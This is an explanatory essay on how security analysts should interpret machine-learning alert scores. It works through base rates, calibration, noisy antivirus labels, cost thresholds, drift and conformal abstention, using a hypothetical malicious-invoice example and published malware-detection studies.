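# Partial explanations and uncertainty when security analysts act on machine-learning decisions

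## What a security classifier gives the analyst

A security classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts security cases into classes, such as malicious or benign for a file, or high or low risk for a traveller. Engineers train it on past cases that people have already labelled. For each new case, the model produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, and if the score passes a threshold, the system sends the case to a security analyst as an alert. The analyst then decides whether to act, for example by deleting a file, cutting a computer off from the network, or having a passenger stopped for questioning.

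The analyst usually decides without knowing how the model reached its number. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, distinguishes model designers, who build and check the system, from model users, who act on its output once it is in service. An analyst working through a queue of alerts is a model user.

### Two kinds of desk

Many analysts work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks for attacks and responds to them. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour. First-tier analysts sort incoming alerts, second-tier analysts investigate incidents, and third-tier analysts do forensics and hunt for threats. Before any analyst is involved, detection tools turn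 raw records from computers and network links into alerts, which other tools then filter, rank and group.

Reported alert volumes range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand a day per centre, according to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in these centres. It notes that no standard benchmark exists. Some of the spread probably comes from counting alerts at different stages. At the one centre that *SherAgent* (2026) describes, thousands of raw alerts came in daily in December 2025, and hundreds needed manual investigation after filtering. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted 24,000 to 134,000 network alerts a day at an American supercomputing centre whose security team had nine members.

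At a border, police or intelligence desk, the classifier gives the analyst a risk score for a person or a journey. In *Doubt and the Algorithm*, Amoore (2019) asks what happens to doubt when machine learning makes even a very doubtful event something to act on. Amoore interviewed designers of neural networks (models built from layers of weighted sums) for border and immigration control. One designer trained his model on past travel and immigration data, then took it to the uniformed operations team to test it against the outputs they were aiming for. The designers changed weights inside the network and watched the risk scores move towards the target or away from it. An analyst who later reads one of those scores does not see how the network was tuned.

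### From an invoice to an alert

A hypothetical mail system scans 100,000 attachments a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier, trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, catches 95 of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It gives a PDF invoice a score of 0.99.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are realistic. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 3.2 million files of six types, including PDFs, with equal numbers of malicious and benign files in the training and test sets. Its basic classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious test files of all types, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the benign ones. The paper also describes the procedure, so readers can follow what would happen to a file like the invoice.

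Training requires labels, which record the class of each past case. Joyce and colleagues got their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus products. They checked each file again at least 90 days after its first submission, to allow time for the products' detection to improve. They labeled a file benign if no product flagged it on a later scan, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the rest.

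The label is a vote among antivirus products, and the training data leaves out files that only two or three of them flagged, which are the files an analyst would most like help with. Amoore makes a related point about border and police systems. Engineers call the labelled data the "ground truth", and the model's output indicates how closely a new case resembles that data. If the labels are wrong or lopsided, the output has the same fault, and the analyst can't detect it from the number.

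The next step, feature extraction, turns the file into numbers. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) defines it as representing each file by a numerical vector of fixed size. Each entry in the vector is a feature, a measurable property of the file. Detectors built for PDFs often count keywords. *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection* (2023) lists typical ones, such as those for embedded JavaScript (program code inside the document) and for an action that starts when someone opens the file. Other features describe the document's internal structure, size, or title length.

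Joyce and colleagues use a more general set of features, which for a PDF comes to 696 numbers. They cover the file's size, its first four bytes, how random its bytes look, how often each byte value occurs, and whether the file contains certain telling strings of text. An accounts clerk would instead check the supplier's name, the amount, the bank account, and whether anyone ordered the goods. The 696 numbers don't directly record any of this, and they couldn't capture most of what the clerk checks because the order book isn't in the file.

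The classifier itself consists of 500 small decision trees. Training builds them one after another, each fitted to reduce the error that the earlier ones leave. A tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on feature values (is the file larger than so many bytes?) and ends in one of up to 64 leaves, each of which holds a positive or negative number. To score a file, the program runs its features through every tree, adds up the 500 numbers and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

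score = 1 / (1 + e^−(t₁ + t₂ + … + t₅₀₀))

Here t₁ is the number from the first tree, t₂ the number from the second, and so on. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of about 4.6 gives 0.99. Many combinations of leaves add up to 4.6, so two files can both score 0.99 for reasons that have almost nothing in common. The neural networks that Amoore discusses compress far more, since they can contain hundreds of millions of weights and still output a single number.

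People then choose the threshold above which a file's score triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more malicious files but raises more false alarms. Amoore quotes two practitioners, Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, who advise designers to experiment with a detector's sensitivity and to weigh finding everything unusual against an alarm rate that staff can handle. The threshold may therefore reflect the size of the team as much as the danger of the files. A file that scores just above it and a file that scores 0.99 both become alerts, while no one is alerted to a malicious file that scores just below it.

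Alerts often pass through one more filter before they reach the analyst. Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann (2017), in *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection*, describe a Microsoft detector for logins from unusual places that at first had a false positive rate of 28%. They added hand-written rules behind the model to recognise company proxies, mobile networks and likely travel, and the rate fell below 0.001%. With such rules in place, the alerts an analyst sees come from the model and the rules together, and she may not know either of them.

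A classifier can give the analyst very little information. In *Getting crazy with nnotes.dll*, a thread on the support forum of the security vendor Elastic, a user posted a complete alert record from November 2023. Elastic's software kept quarantining a component of HCL Notes, an office mail program. Only four entries in the record concern the classifier: the model's name, its version, a threshold of 0.58 and a score of 1. The user had already found a way to exempt the file and wanted to know why the software classified it as dangerous. According to the reply, a higher score means more correlation with known malware, and beyond that "there isn't more information for you to dig into".

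According to the same reply, some versions of the software report a score of 1.0 whenever a file matches a signature (a stored pattern that identifies known malware), whatever the model calculated. The posted record shows a match with a signature named after a harmless test string that people use to check that antivirus software works, so the 1 may not have come from the model. The record also has a "risk score" of 73, which the alert rule's settings pair with the severity label "high". A newcomer could easily mistake this score for a probability of 73%.

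Elastic's *Malicious File*, a guide to investigating such alerts, points analysts to the score and the model version, then lists things to find out for themselves: whether the file has a valid signature from its publisher, which folder it is in, which process put it there, whether it appears on other machines, and whether the same user or computer has set off other alerts. Elastic's models cover Windows and macOS programs, so the invoice would need a somewhat different list, with the sender and the order book near the top.

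### Four questions about one alert

An analyst who opens the alert for the invoice may want to know any of these:

- What did the model decide?
- How likely is it to be right?
- What did the decision depend on?
- What is true of the case itself?

They are easy to run together, because a single sentence like "the system says it's malware, 99%" seems to deal with most of them. The alert settles only what the model decided: it classed the invoice as malicious, with a score of 0.99. (Even that can go wrong, as the Notes component shows.)

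Whether the 0.99 score is the probability that the model is right depends on the model's calibration, meaning whether about 99% of the files with that score really are malicious, and on how rare malicious files are in the mail.

Suppose a colleague finds that the score was high mainly because the PDF contains a script that runs on opening. This explains what the decision depended on, but not how often such alerts are right. The analyst would need a track record of past alerts to judge that, and the track record would not explain this alert. The explanation can also be correct even if the invoice is harmless. For example, the supplier's billing software might put a small script into every form to check the totals.

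In network defence, an alert is often correct even though the behaviour it flags has a legitimate explanation. Practitioners call this a benign trigger. For example, Siva Kumar and colleagues built a detector for programs whose names imitate familiar ones, a trick that attackers use. It flagged psping.exe, which does closely resemble ping.exe, but investigators found that engineers were using a popular system utility. The analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, attributed most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers.

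Yang and colleagues estimated that benign triggers made up 49% of the alerts at their supercomputing centre, and that real attacks that failed made up at least another 27%. These percentages probably don't apply to an ordinary company, since this was one research centre with an unusually open network, and its alerts came from hand-written rules rather than a trained classifier. But an analyst looking for break-ins would still get alerts like these from a perfect classifier if it were built to recognise suspicious behaviour.

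Knowing whether a file is malicious doesn't reveal what the model relied on, either. If the analyst opens the invoice on an isolated machine and watches it download malware, she can close the case, but she still can't tell whether the model responded to the script or to something about the file's size that malicious files in the training data happened to share. Nadeem and colleagues warn that a model can perform well by relying on incorrect associations of this kind and then fail to generalise. The answer doesn't change the verdict on this invoice, but it should strongly affect how far she trusts the next alert.

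The truth about a case is much harder to get at the border desk, because an analyst can run a file to see what it does but has no such test for a traveller's intentions. If officers turn the traveller away, nobody finds out what would have happened had they let the traveller in. The analyst often has to act, and later defend herself, based on what she knows about the model's decision and whatever other evidence she has.

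People disagree about how much the analyst can expect to learn about what a decision depended on. A full explanation states everything the decision depended on, so that someone could derive the decision from it. For a file in Joyce and colleagues' system, it would have to include at least the feature values, all 500 trees and the threshold.

An analyst gives a partial account of a decision when she states some of what it depended on, says what she doesn't know, and is willing to revise the account. For example, she might write that the script raised the invoice's score, that she doesn't know what else did, and that she will correct the note if she finds out.

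## What the score says about the case

The invoice scored 0.99, but in this mail system its chance of being malicious is about 9%, not 99%. The chance is this low because of the base rate, the share of all cases that belong to the class the analyst is looking for. Here, 100 files in 100,000 are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%.

The daily totals already show the problem. The classifier catches 95 of the 100 malicious attachments and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 999 false alarms. The analysts therefore receive 1,094 alerts, and the share of real ones is:

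95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

People use "false positive rate" loosely for both the 1% of harmless files that are flagged and the 91.3% of alerts that are false. Only the second figure describes the analyst's queue. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with formalising the point that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces more false alarms than a team can accept. To make half of its alerts real, the mail system would have to cut its false alarms to 95 a day, or just under 0.1% of harmless files.

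### From 0.99 to 9%

The 8.7% is an average over all alerts, but the invoice has its own score, which is easier to correct in odds. A score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 0.99/0.01, or 99 to 1. The classifier was trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, so its starting odds were even and the whole factor of 99 comes from the file's features. Files like this one are therefore 99 times as common among malicious files as among harmless ones.

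In the mail, the starting odds are 100 to 99,900, or 1/999. Multiplying the two gives:

odds = 99 × 1/999 ≈ 0.099

probability = 0.099 / 1.099 ≈ 9%

The same correction can also be made inside the model. The 500 trees gave the invoice a total of about 4.6. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 999, about 6.9, leaves −2.3, which corresponds to a score of 0.09.

This assumes that 0.99 was the right number for the balanced collection. It also assumes that malicious and harmless files in the mail look like those in training, and that only the proportion of each differs. Drift (a change in the cases since training) can make this second assumption false.

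Tiny differences in the score matter a lot at the top of the scale. The correction turns a score of 0.999 into 50% and a score of 0.9999 into 91%. A display that rounds to two decimals shows both scores as 1.00.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a score of p, a share p really belongs to the class. Writing S for the score and Y = 1 for a malicious file, the condition is:

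P(Y = 1 | S = p) = p, for every score p that the classifier gives

To check this, engineers group past cases by score and count how many in each group were malicious. Here is what ten days of alerts might look like in the mail system, with invented figures that add up to the totals above:

| Typical score | Alerts | Malicious | Share malicious | Score after base-rate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
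| 0.93 | 3,516 | 46 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.965 | 4,316 | 116 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 0.99 | 1,868 | 168 | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 1,240 | 620 | 50% | 50% |

The raw scores are badly calibrated for this mail, although they may be perfectly calibrated for the balanced collection. The corrected scores match because the example makes both assumptions true. Real data would scatter around the corrected values and might differ from them systematically.

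When it does, engineers can fit a correction to past cases. Temperature scaling, common with neural networks, takes the total that the model computes before squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1, and divides it by a single number T:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total/T))

To find T, engineers take labelled cases that the model did not train on and compute the total for each. They then try different values of T and measure how badly the resulting scores fit the labels, usually with the log loss, which adds −ln(score) for each malicious case and −ln(1 − score) for each harmless one. They keep the T with the smallest loss and use it for every new case. With a T of 2, the invoice's total of 4.6 would become 2.3 and its score would fall to 0.91.

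Temperature scaling can reduce general overconfidence but can't correct for the base rate. Dividing a positive total by a positive T leaves it positive, so a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5, and no value of T can bring the invoice's score down to 9%. Platt scaling, a similar method, multiplies the total by one fitted number and adds another. If those numbers are 1 and −6.9, the result is the same as the base-rate correction.

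Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of malice, not that the chance follows a particular curve. Suppose six set-aside files, ordered from lowest to highest score, are labeled 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means malicious.

1. Start with each label as its own estimate.
2. Move up the list and look for a place where the estimate falls. The second file has 1 and the third has 0, so merge them and give both the average, 1/2.
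3. The fourth file has 0, which is again lower, so merge it too. The three files now share an estimate of 1/3.
4. The last two files have 1, so nothing falls any more. The estimates are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

A new file then gets the estimate for the set-aside files with the closest scores. In the last step, the method gives a 100% chance of malice based on only two files, which is a weakness. It needs many cases, and malicious ones are scarce in real mail. Engineers might use the balanced collection instead, but a correction fitted to it would leave the invoice at about 99%.

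Even a well-calibrated score is right only on average over a group. Of the 1,868 alerts at 0.99, 9% are malicious. But 1,401 of them might have come from known senders, with 28 malicious (2%), and the other 467 from unknown senders, with 140 malicious (30%). The 9% rate would then be wrong for both kinds of sender. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. A classifier that gave every attachment in this mail system a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help analysts tell malicious attachments from harmless ones.

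### The labels behind the number

The "malicious" column of a calibration table counts files that were labelled malicious, whether or not they are. The antivirus votes behind most malware labels change over time. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 new Windows program files daily for over a year, starting in August 2018, and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. Over half of the changes in verdict were reversed the next day. In about 15% of the changes, the engine had the same version and update date on both days.

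Labels are much steadier when two engines, rather than one, must flag a file before it is labeled malicious. Under the one-vote rule, 41.6% of the files changed labels at least once during the year, compared with 3.1% under the two-vote rule. Yet 50 of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed used the one-vote rule, and 104 took only a single snapshot of the results.

Stable labels can still be wrong. Some engines' verdicts are strongly correlated, so five votes may amount to fewer than five independent results. Joyce and colleagues therefore had good reason to count unrelated products.

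In *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, later scans reclassified as benign 0.8% of the roughly 370,000 apps labeled as malware. The share was 5.2% for apps from 2017 and close to zero for most other years. The researchers also trained detectors on malware with exactly four votes, exactly five, and so on up to thirteen. The number of votes made little difference to average accuracy, and they suspect that changes in the apps over time hurt the detectors more than label noise did. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the test couldn't reveal errors that most engines share, because the engines also supplied the test labels.

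*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) has the same difficulty with models that predict which apps will be removed from Google's store. If the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, a perfectly corrected model scores lower because its correct predictions don't match the wrong labels.

One way around this is to get labels from another source, as Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *AndroTruth*, which used experts' technical reports on 8,172 samples of Android malware. Two automatic tools that combine antivirus results agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on 25.38% of the samples that both had labelled. The disagreements were about which family the malware belonged to, not whether it was malware, so the figure has little bearing on the invoice. A smaller finding is more worrying for the invoice. In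 the available scans, some samples of one malware family, Gigabud, were not flagged by any engine. With labels like those of Joyce and colleagues, such files could enter the training data as benign.

Small labelling errors also matter more when the class is rare. If 0.1% of harmless attachments are mislabelled as malicious, that adds 100 files a day, as many as the truly malicious ones, so half of the files labelled "malicious" would be harmless. In a balanced collection, the same error rate would make only about one in a thousand malicious labels wrong.

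### When to look and when to block

Whether 9% is a lot depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose an investigation costs 1 unit, wrongly blocking a harmless file costs 25, and missing an attack costs 50. If p is the probability that the file is malicious, the expected costs are:

- deliver without looking: 50p
- investigate: 1
- block without looking: 25(1 − p)

Investigating has a lower expected loss than delivering when 50p is greater than 1, which means p is above 2%. If the analyst can only block or deliver, blocking has the lower expected loss when 25(1 − p) is less than 50p, which means p is above about 33%. For the invoice, the expected loss is 4.5 units for delivering, 1 for investigating and 22.75 for blocking, so she should investigate it rather than block it.

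The 33% threshold applies when she can't investigate, or has investigated and still can't tell. If an investigation always revealed the truth for 1 unit, investigating first would be better than blocking until p reached 96%. A less reliable investigation also raises the lower threshold. If it missed a fifth of attacks, investigating would be worthwhile only when p was above 2.5%.

In raw scores, the 2% threshold is about 0.953 and the 33% threshold about 0.998. With these thresholds, the alerts at 0.93 in the table aren't worth investigating, even though about 1 in 76 is malicious. Dropping them still leaves 742 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, that is about 124 hours of work, or a full day for 15 people. A team of five can't investigate them all, so each investigation takes time from another. The 1 unit assigned to an investigation is therefore too low, and the threshold should rise.

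Some teams limit the share of attacks they miss instead of assigning a penalty to each one. Ndichu and colleagues describe filters that suppress as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of attacks suppressed below a limit, typically 2% in production systems.

The same calculation applies at a border desk, but the consequences are harder to add up because the agency pays for an officer's time, while a wrongful refusal harms the traveller. No dataset contains the right weights for these consequences at either desk, so somebody in the organisation has to choose them, and that choice affects the decision as much as the score does.

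### How many alerts are false in practice

Good counts of false alerts from real security operations centres are scarce. The 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues has "99%" in its title, but it was qualitative, with a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. It is better evidence of how analysts see the problem than of how often alerts are false.

Ndichu and colleagues cite a measured rate from the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or between 2 and 13 a day, were linked to a true attack. Many of the other alerts were failed attacks or benign triggers, so they were not strictly false. The alert data end in 2022.

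Newer work describes the burden but gives no comparable rate. After a field study in a working centre, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) still describe an overwhelming number of false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) points to detection rules that aren't specific enough, and repeats a criticism of machine-learning filters as "end of pipe" solutions, which deal with alerts after those rules have produced them. Ndichu and colleagues found that few of their 87 core studies came from production or field settings. Any single percentage for the whole industry in 2026 would be a guess.

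Individual systems can do far better than the mail example. The Microsoft login detector that Siva Kumar and colleagues described flagged 280 million logins before they added hand-written rules. With the rules, the same traffic would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms.

Ndichu and colleagues also cite a 2021 screening system by Ban and others that caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts with a false positive rate of 0.001%. A mail classifier with those rates would raise about one false alarm a day and nearly 100 real ones, so 99% of its alerts would be real. But the result comes from one organisation and used features that aren't public, and Ban is also an author of the survey.

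### A proposal to display costs alongside confidence

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that analysts should see a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation based on costs. Their threshold for passing an alert on for investigation is:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

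With costs of 25 and 50, this gives the 33% above. Their own example uses a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, which gives 9.09%. The invoice, at 9.02%, would fall just short, so the analyst would close it.

They tested the idea on UNSW-NB15, a public benchmark of network traffic, with two classifiers and three decision rules. The baseline escalates an alert when the raw score is at least 0.5. A second rule, meant to represent an analyst who misuses displayed confidence, raises that threshold to 0.7. The proposed rule uses calibrated scores and the 0.0909 threshold.

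| Classifier | Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Raw, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Raw, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

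The proposed rule cuts the cost by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). The abstract overstates this reduction as "orders of magnitude". For the random forest, the rule meant to show the harm of misused confidence also has a slightly lower cost than the baseline.

A bigger problem is that the proposed rule changes the scores and the threshold together. None of the three conditions applies the 0.0909 threshold to the raw scores, so we can't tell from the table how much calibration contributed. The lower threshold probably accounts for most of the difference, since escalating more alerts reduces misses, which are weighted ten times as heavily as false alarms. The proposal also includes a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts even when they fall below the threshold. But the safety rule applies only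 to scores between 0.45 and 0.55, which the 0.0909 threshold already escalates, so it could not have changed any decision in this test.

Nobody has tested the display on people. The experiment uses the three numerical cut-offs in place of analysts, and the 0.7 is an assumption about how a person would react to seeing raw confidence. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would sort the same alerts under all three displays, but left it for future work because they had limited resources and needed ethics approval.

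## When the model should not be relied on for a case

The 9% estimate for the invoice assumes that malicious and harmless files in the mail look like those in the training data. If the invoice looks like neither, both the 0.99 score and the 9% estimate are nearly useless. A system can then abstain, giving no verdict and passing the case to a person or another test. To abstain on the right cases, it needs a measure of uncertainty besides the score.

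### Overlapping classes and missing knowledge

*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (Yumlembam, Issac and Jacob, 2025) distinguishes data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Statisticians also call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

Data uncertainty includes overlap between classes, where harmless and malicious cases have the same feature values. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, mention apps that ask for access to a phone's contacts, which is suspicious in a torch app but normal in a messaging app. If the features record the request but not the app's purpose, more training data will show how often such apps are malicious but won't let the model tell the malicious ones from the harmless ones.

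Data uncertainty, which Yumlembam and colleagues call irreducible, is irreducible only for a fixed set of features. In the mail example, knowing the sender split a group of alerts with a 9% rate into one group with a 2% rate and another with a 30% rate. An analyst who faces overlap should therefore look for evidence the features don't include.

Model uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, for example when a network detector encounters a type of attack that wasn't in its training data. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) describes the usual trade-off between detectors that learn from labelled attacks, which often fail on new types, and detectors that learn only from normal traffic, which can flag new types but raise many false alarms. More labelled examples help reduce this uncertainty, and until someone supplies them the analyst should give the score little weight.

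Both kinds of uncertainty also occur at a border desk. Overlap can occur when two travellers have identical records but only one overstays. Knowledge can be missing when a traveller holds a type of visa introduced after the model was trained. The measurements below all come from malware and network data, so they don't show how well abstention would work at a border.

### Drift

Knowledge that was adequate at training time can become inadequate through drift. Barbero and colleagues separate three kinds of change, which in the mail system might look like this:

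- **Covariate shift:** some features become more or less common. Suppliers adopt billing software that puts a script into every invoice.
- **Label shift:** the base rate changes. A criminal campaign raises the number of malicious attachments from 100 to 300 a day.
- **Concept drift in the strict sense:** the same features come to mean something else. Attackers start sending files whose 696 numbers match those of ordinary invoices.

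The base-rate correction can handle the campaign if someone notices the new rate, but it cannot handle the scripts or the disguised files. In practice it is hard to tell how much error each kind of change causes, so security researchers often call all of them concept drift.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) adds that drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and that abrupt drift is the easiest to detect. Waiting for accuracy to fall is a poor way to detect drift in malware because reliable labels arrive late; Joyce and colleagues waited at least 90 days for theirs. The 2026 paper instead looks for changes in the files, which requires no labels.

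### Why an unfamiliar case can get a high score

A score doesn't show whether the training data contained anything similar to the case. In the classifier from the invoice example, each of the 500 trees assigns every file to a leaf, however unusual the file is. A test for whether a file is larger than one megabyte gives the same result for a two-megabyte file and a two-gigabyte file. An unusual file gets a high score if it lands in leaves with large positive numbers. In a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the score becomes more extreme the farther a case lies from the boundary between the classes, so a very unusual case can get the most confident score of all.

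Models with several classes have a further problem, because their probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes they were given. *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier for benign files, malware A and malware B. When a file from malware C arrives, all three possible answers are wrong, but the probabilities still add up to 1.

*VX-One* (2026) measured how confident such wrong answers can be on network traffic. The experiment left one attack family at a time out of training and tested the model on that family. In five of seven rounds on one dataset, the median top probability for the unseen attacks was at least 0.999. With a fixed confidence threshold, the model almost never abstained. It mostly classed the attacks as benign, so they would have raised no alert. Using the gap between the two highest probabilities didn't help, because a top probability of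 0.999 leaves at most 0.001 for any other class.

### Conformal evaluation, step by step

Conformal evaluation compares a new case with past cases of the class that the model chose. For the invoice, it could work as follows.

1. **Choose a strangeness measure**, which researchers call a nonconformity measure. Here, engineers put the 696 features on a common scale, find the ten malicious training files most similar to the invoice, and take the average distance to them. A larger distance means a stranger file.
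2. **Set aside a calibration set.** The engineers keep 199 known malicious files out of training and compute the strangeness of each in the same way.
3. **Compute the p-value.** Suppose 3 of the 199 files are at least as strange as the invoice. Then p = (3 + 1) / (199 + 1) = 0.02. The added ones count the invoice itself.
4. **Apply a rejection threshold.** If the threshold is 0.05, the system rejects the model's verdict and passes the invoice to an analyst.

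If the invoice comes from the same source as the 199 calibration files, the chance that its p-value falls at or below the 0.05 threshold is at most 5%. This is because the invoice is equally likely to hold any rank in strangeness among the 200 files, and its p-value is that low only if it is one of the ten strangest. The chance of that is 10/200, or 5%, and ties can only make it smaller. This guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the files would not change the probability of the data.

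A p-value of 0.02 therefore means that at most 2% of files from that source would get a p-value this low. It does not mean that the invoice has a 2% chance of being malicious or that the model has a 98% chance of being wrong. With 199 calibration files, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, so a threshold of 0.001 would need at least 999 files. Barbero and colleagues do not add 1 to the numerator and denominator, so their p-value here would be 3/199, or 0.015. The difference hardly matters in large calibration sets.

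The engineers can also compare the invoice with known harmless files. Unlike the model's probabilities, the two p-values don't have to add up to 1, so they can help the analyst tell overlap from missing knowledge:

| p-value against malicious files | p-value against harmless files | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.01 | Fits the "malicious" verdict |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | Typical of both classes: overlap |
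| 0.02 | 0.40 | Looks harmless, so the verdict is doubtful |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | Unlike either class: missing knowledge |

Barbero and colleagues call the p-value for the chosen class its credibility, and they define confidence as 1 minus the highest p-value among the other classes. In the last row, the verdict has a credibility of 0.02 but a confidence of 0.99, because the invoice fits the harmless class even less well than the chosen one. An analyst who saw only the confidence would not see that the invoice fits the chosen class poorly.

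The result also depends heavily on the strangeness measure. For a tree-based classifier of Windows programs, Barbero and colleagues used the model's own score, so malicious verdicts with lower scores counted as stranger. In the ten days of mail described earlier, 380 of the 1,000 malicious attachments scored about 0.99 or less, including the 50 that the classifier missed. By this measure, the invoice's p-value would be about 0.38, and the system would accept the verdict. A strangeness measure based on the model's score won't flag an unfamiliar file that gets a confident score.

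### The tests on drifting malware

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, introduced conformal evaluation to detect an ageing malware classifier before its performance collapses. They trained a linear classifier on about 129,000 Android apps from 2010 to 2012 and tested it on 4,500 harmless and 4,500 malicious apps from a second collection, which ran to 2014. Without abstention, the classifier missed 2,890 of the malicious apps.

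With p-value thresholds, the system rejected 2,627 of the 9,000 verdicts. About 91% of the rejected verdicts were wrong, and the other 241 were correct verdicts on harmless apps. Among the verdicts it kept, the number of missed malicious apps fell to 504 and the overall error rate from 32% to 8%.

In a second test, they trained a classifier on seven families of Windows malware and gave it files from an eighth, Tracur. The classifier assigned most of the Tracur files to the Vundo family, but the files' p-values were close to zero for every known family. This is the pattern in the last row of the table above.

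Barbero and colleagues, one of whom had worked on the original, found two serious faults in it. First, the Android test combined two separate collections of apps, which made the new apps unusually easy to tell apart from the training apps. On a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the training and test malware scored 697, compared with an average of 190 in their own data, which came from a single collection. Second, the original method trained a new model for every training example, which they estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data, whereas their fastest replacement took 11.5 hours.

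The main test used 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. Apps from the first year were for training and calibration, and those from the other four were for month-by-month testing. The table gives F1 over those 48 months. F1 combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of malware caught, and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Calibration method | No abstention | Kept cases | Rejected cases | Kept cases, thresholds on probabilities |
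|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.388 |
| Ten splits, one final model | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.531 |
| Ten splits, ten models voting | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 | 0.532 |

Without abstention, the classifier became worse than random guessing in under a year. Even the two weaker abstention methods kept F1 above 0.8 for two years on the cases the classifier still decided.

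I would read two of these columns more cautiously than the paper does.

The F1 scores of zero for rejected cases show only that the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware, because F1 ignores harmless apps that are correctly classified. They do not establish that every rejected app would have been misclassified, as Barbero and colleagues concluded. The rejected group in the 2017 test also had an F1 of zero, despite 241 correct verdicts.

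The advantage over probabilities is also hard to attribute to the p-values themselves. For this type of classifier, the strangeness measure is closeness to the decision boundary, so within each class a more confident score always means an equal or higher p-value, and any p-value threshold matches some threshold on the score. With a single final model, the advantage probably comes mostly from where the search placed the thresholds.

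The revision also included a test on PDFs, which are closer to the invoice. The files came from five weeks in 2012 and showed little drift. Probability thresholds worked much better on these files than on the Android apps, but conformal evaluation still did better, with an F1 of 1.0 on the kept cases in most periods.

CADE measures strangeness with a separate neural network, an autoencoder, trained to compress each file into a few numbers so that files of the same class end up close together and files of different classes far apart. A file that lies far from every class counts as drifting. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that this detects drifting samples effectively. Barbero and colleagues object that the comparison of CADE with conformal evaluation left out Transcend's thresholds. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) raises the more basic problem that the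 separate network may overlook patterns the classifier depends on, and so miss drift that affects it.

### Ensembles and Bayesian models

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same task. Disagreement among them can help distinguish overlap between classes from missing knowledge. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, from 0 bits at a probability of 0% or 100% to 1 bit at 50%.

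Suppose two models both give a file a 50% chance of being malicious. Each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does their average, so the gap is zero. This suggests that the malicious and benign classes overlap for files like this one. Now suppose one model gives 1% and the other 99%. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, but their average, 50%, has an entropy of 1 bit. The gap of 0.92 bits suggests that the training data didn't determine how to classify such files.

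Yumlembam and colleagues used measures of this kind as strangeness measures in conformal evaluation. Their hardest test used mostly packed malware, whose contents are compressed or encrypted until the program runs. The system accepted incorrect verdicts at a rate of 22.8% with a single model's probabilities and 16% with the ensemble. Surprisingly, they credit the improvement mainly to the average entropy of the models' predictions and the entropy of the average prediction, rather than to the difference between the two, which is supposed to isolate missing knowledge. The division in the two-model example may therefore not hold for real files. Models trained on the same data can also have the same gaps in what they learned and agree confidently on an unfamiliar file.

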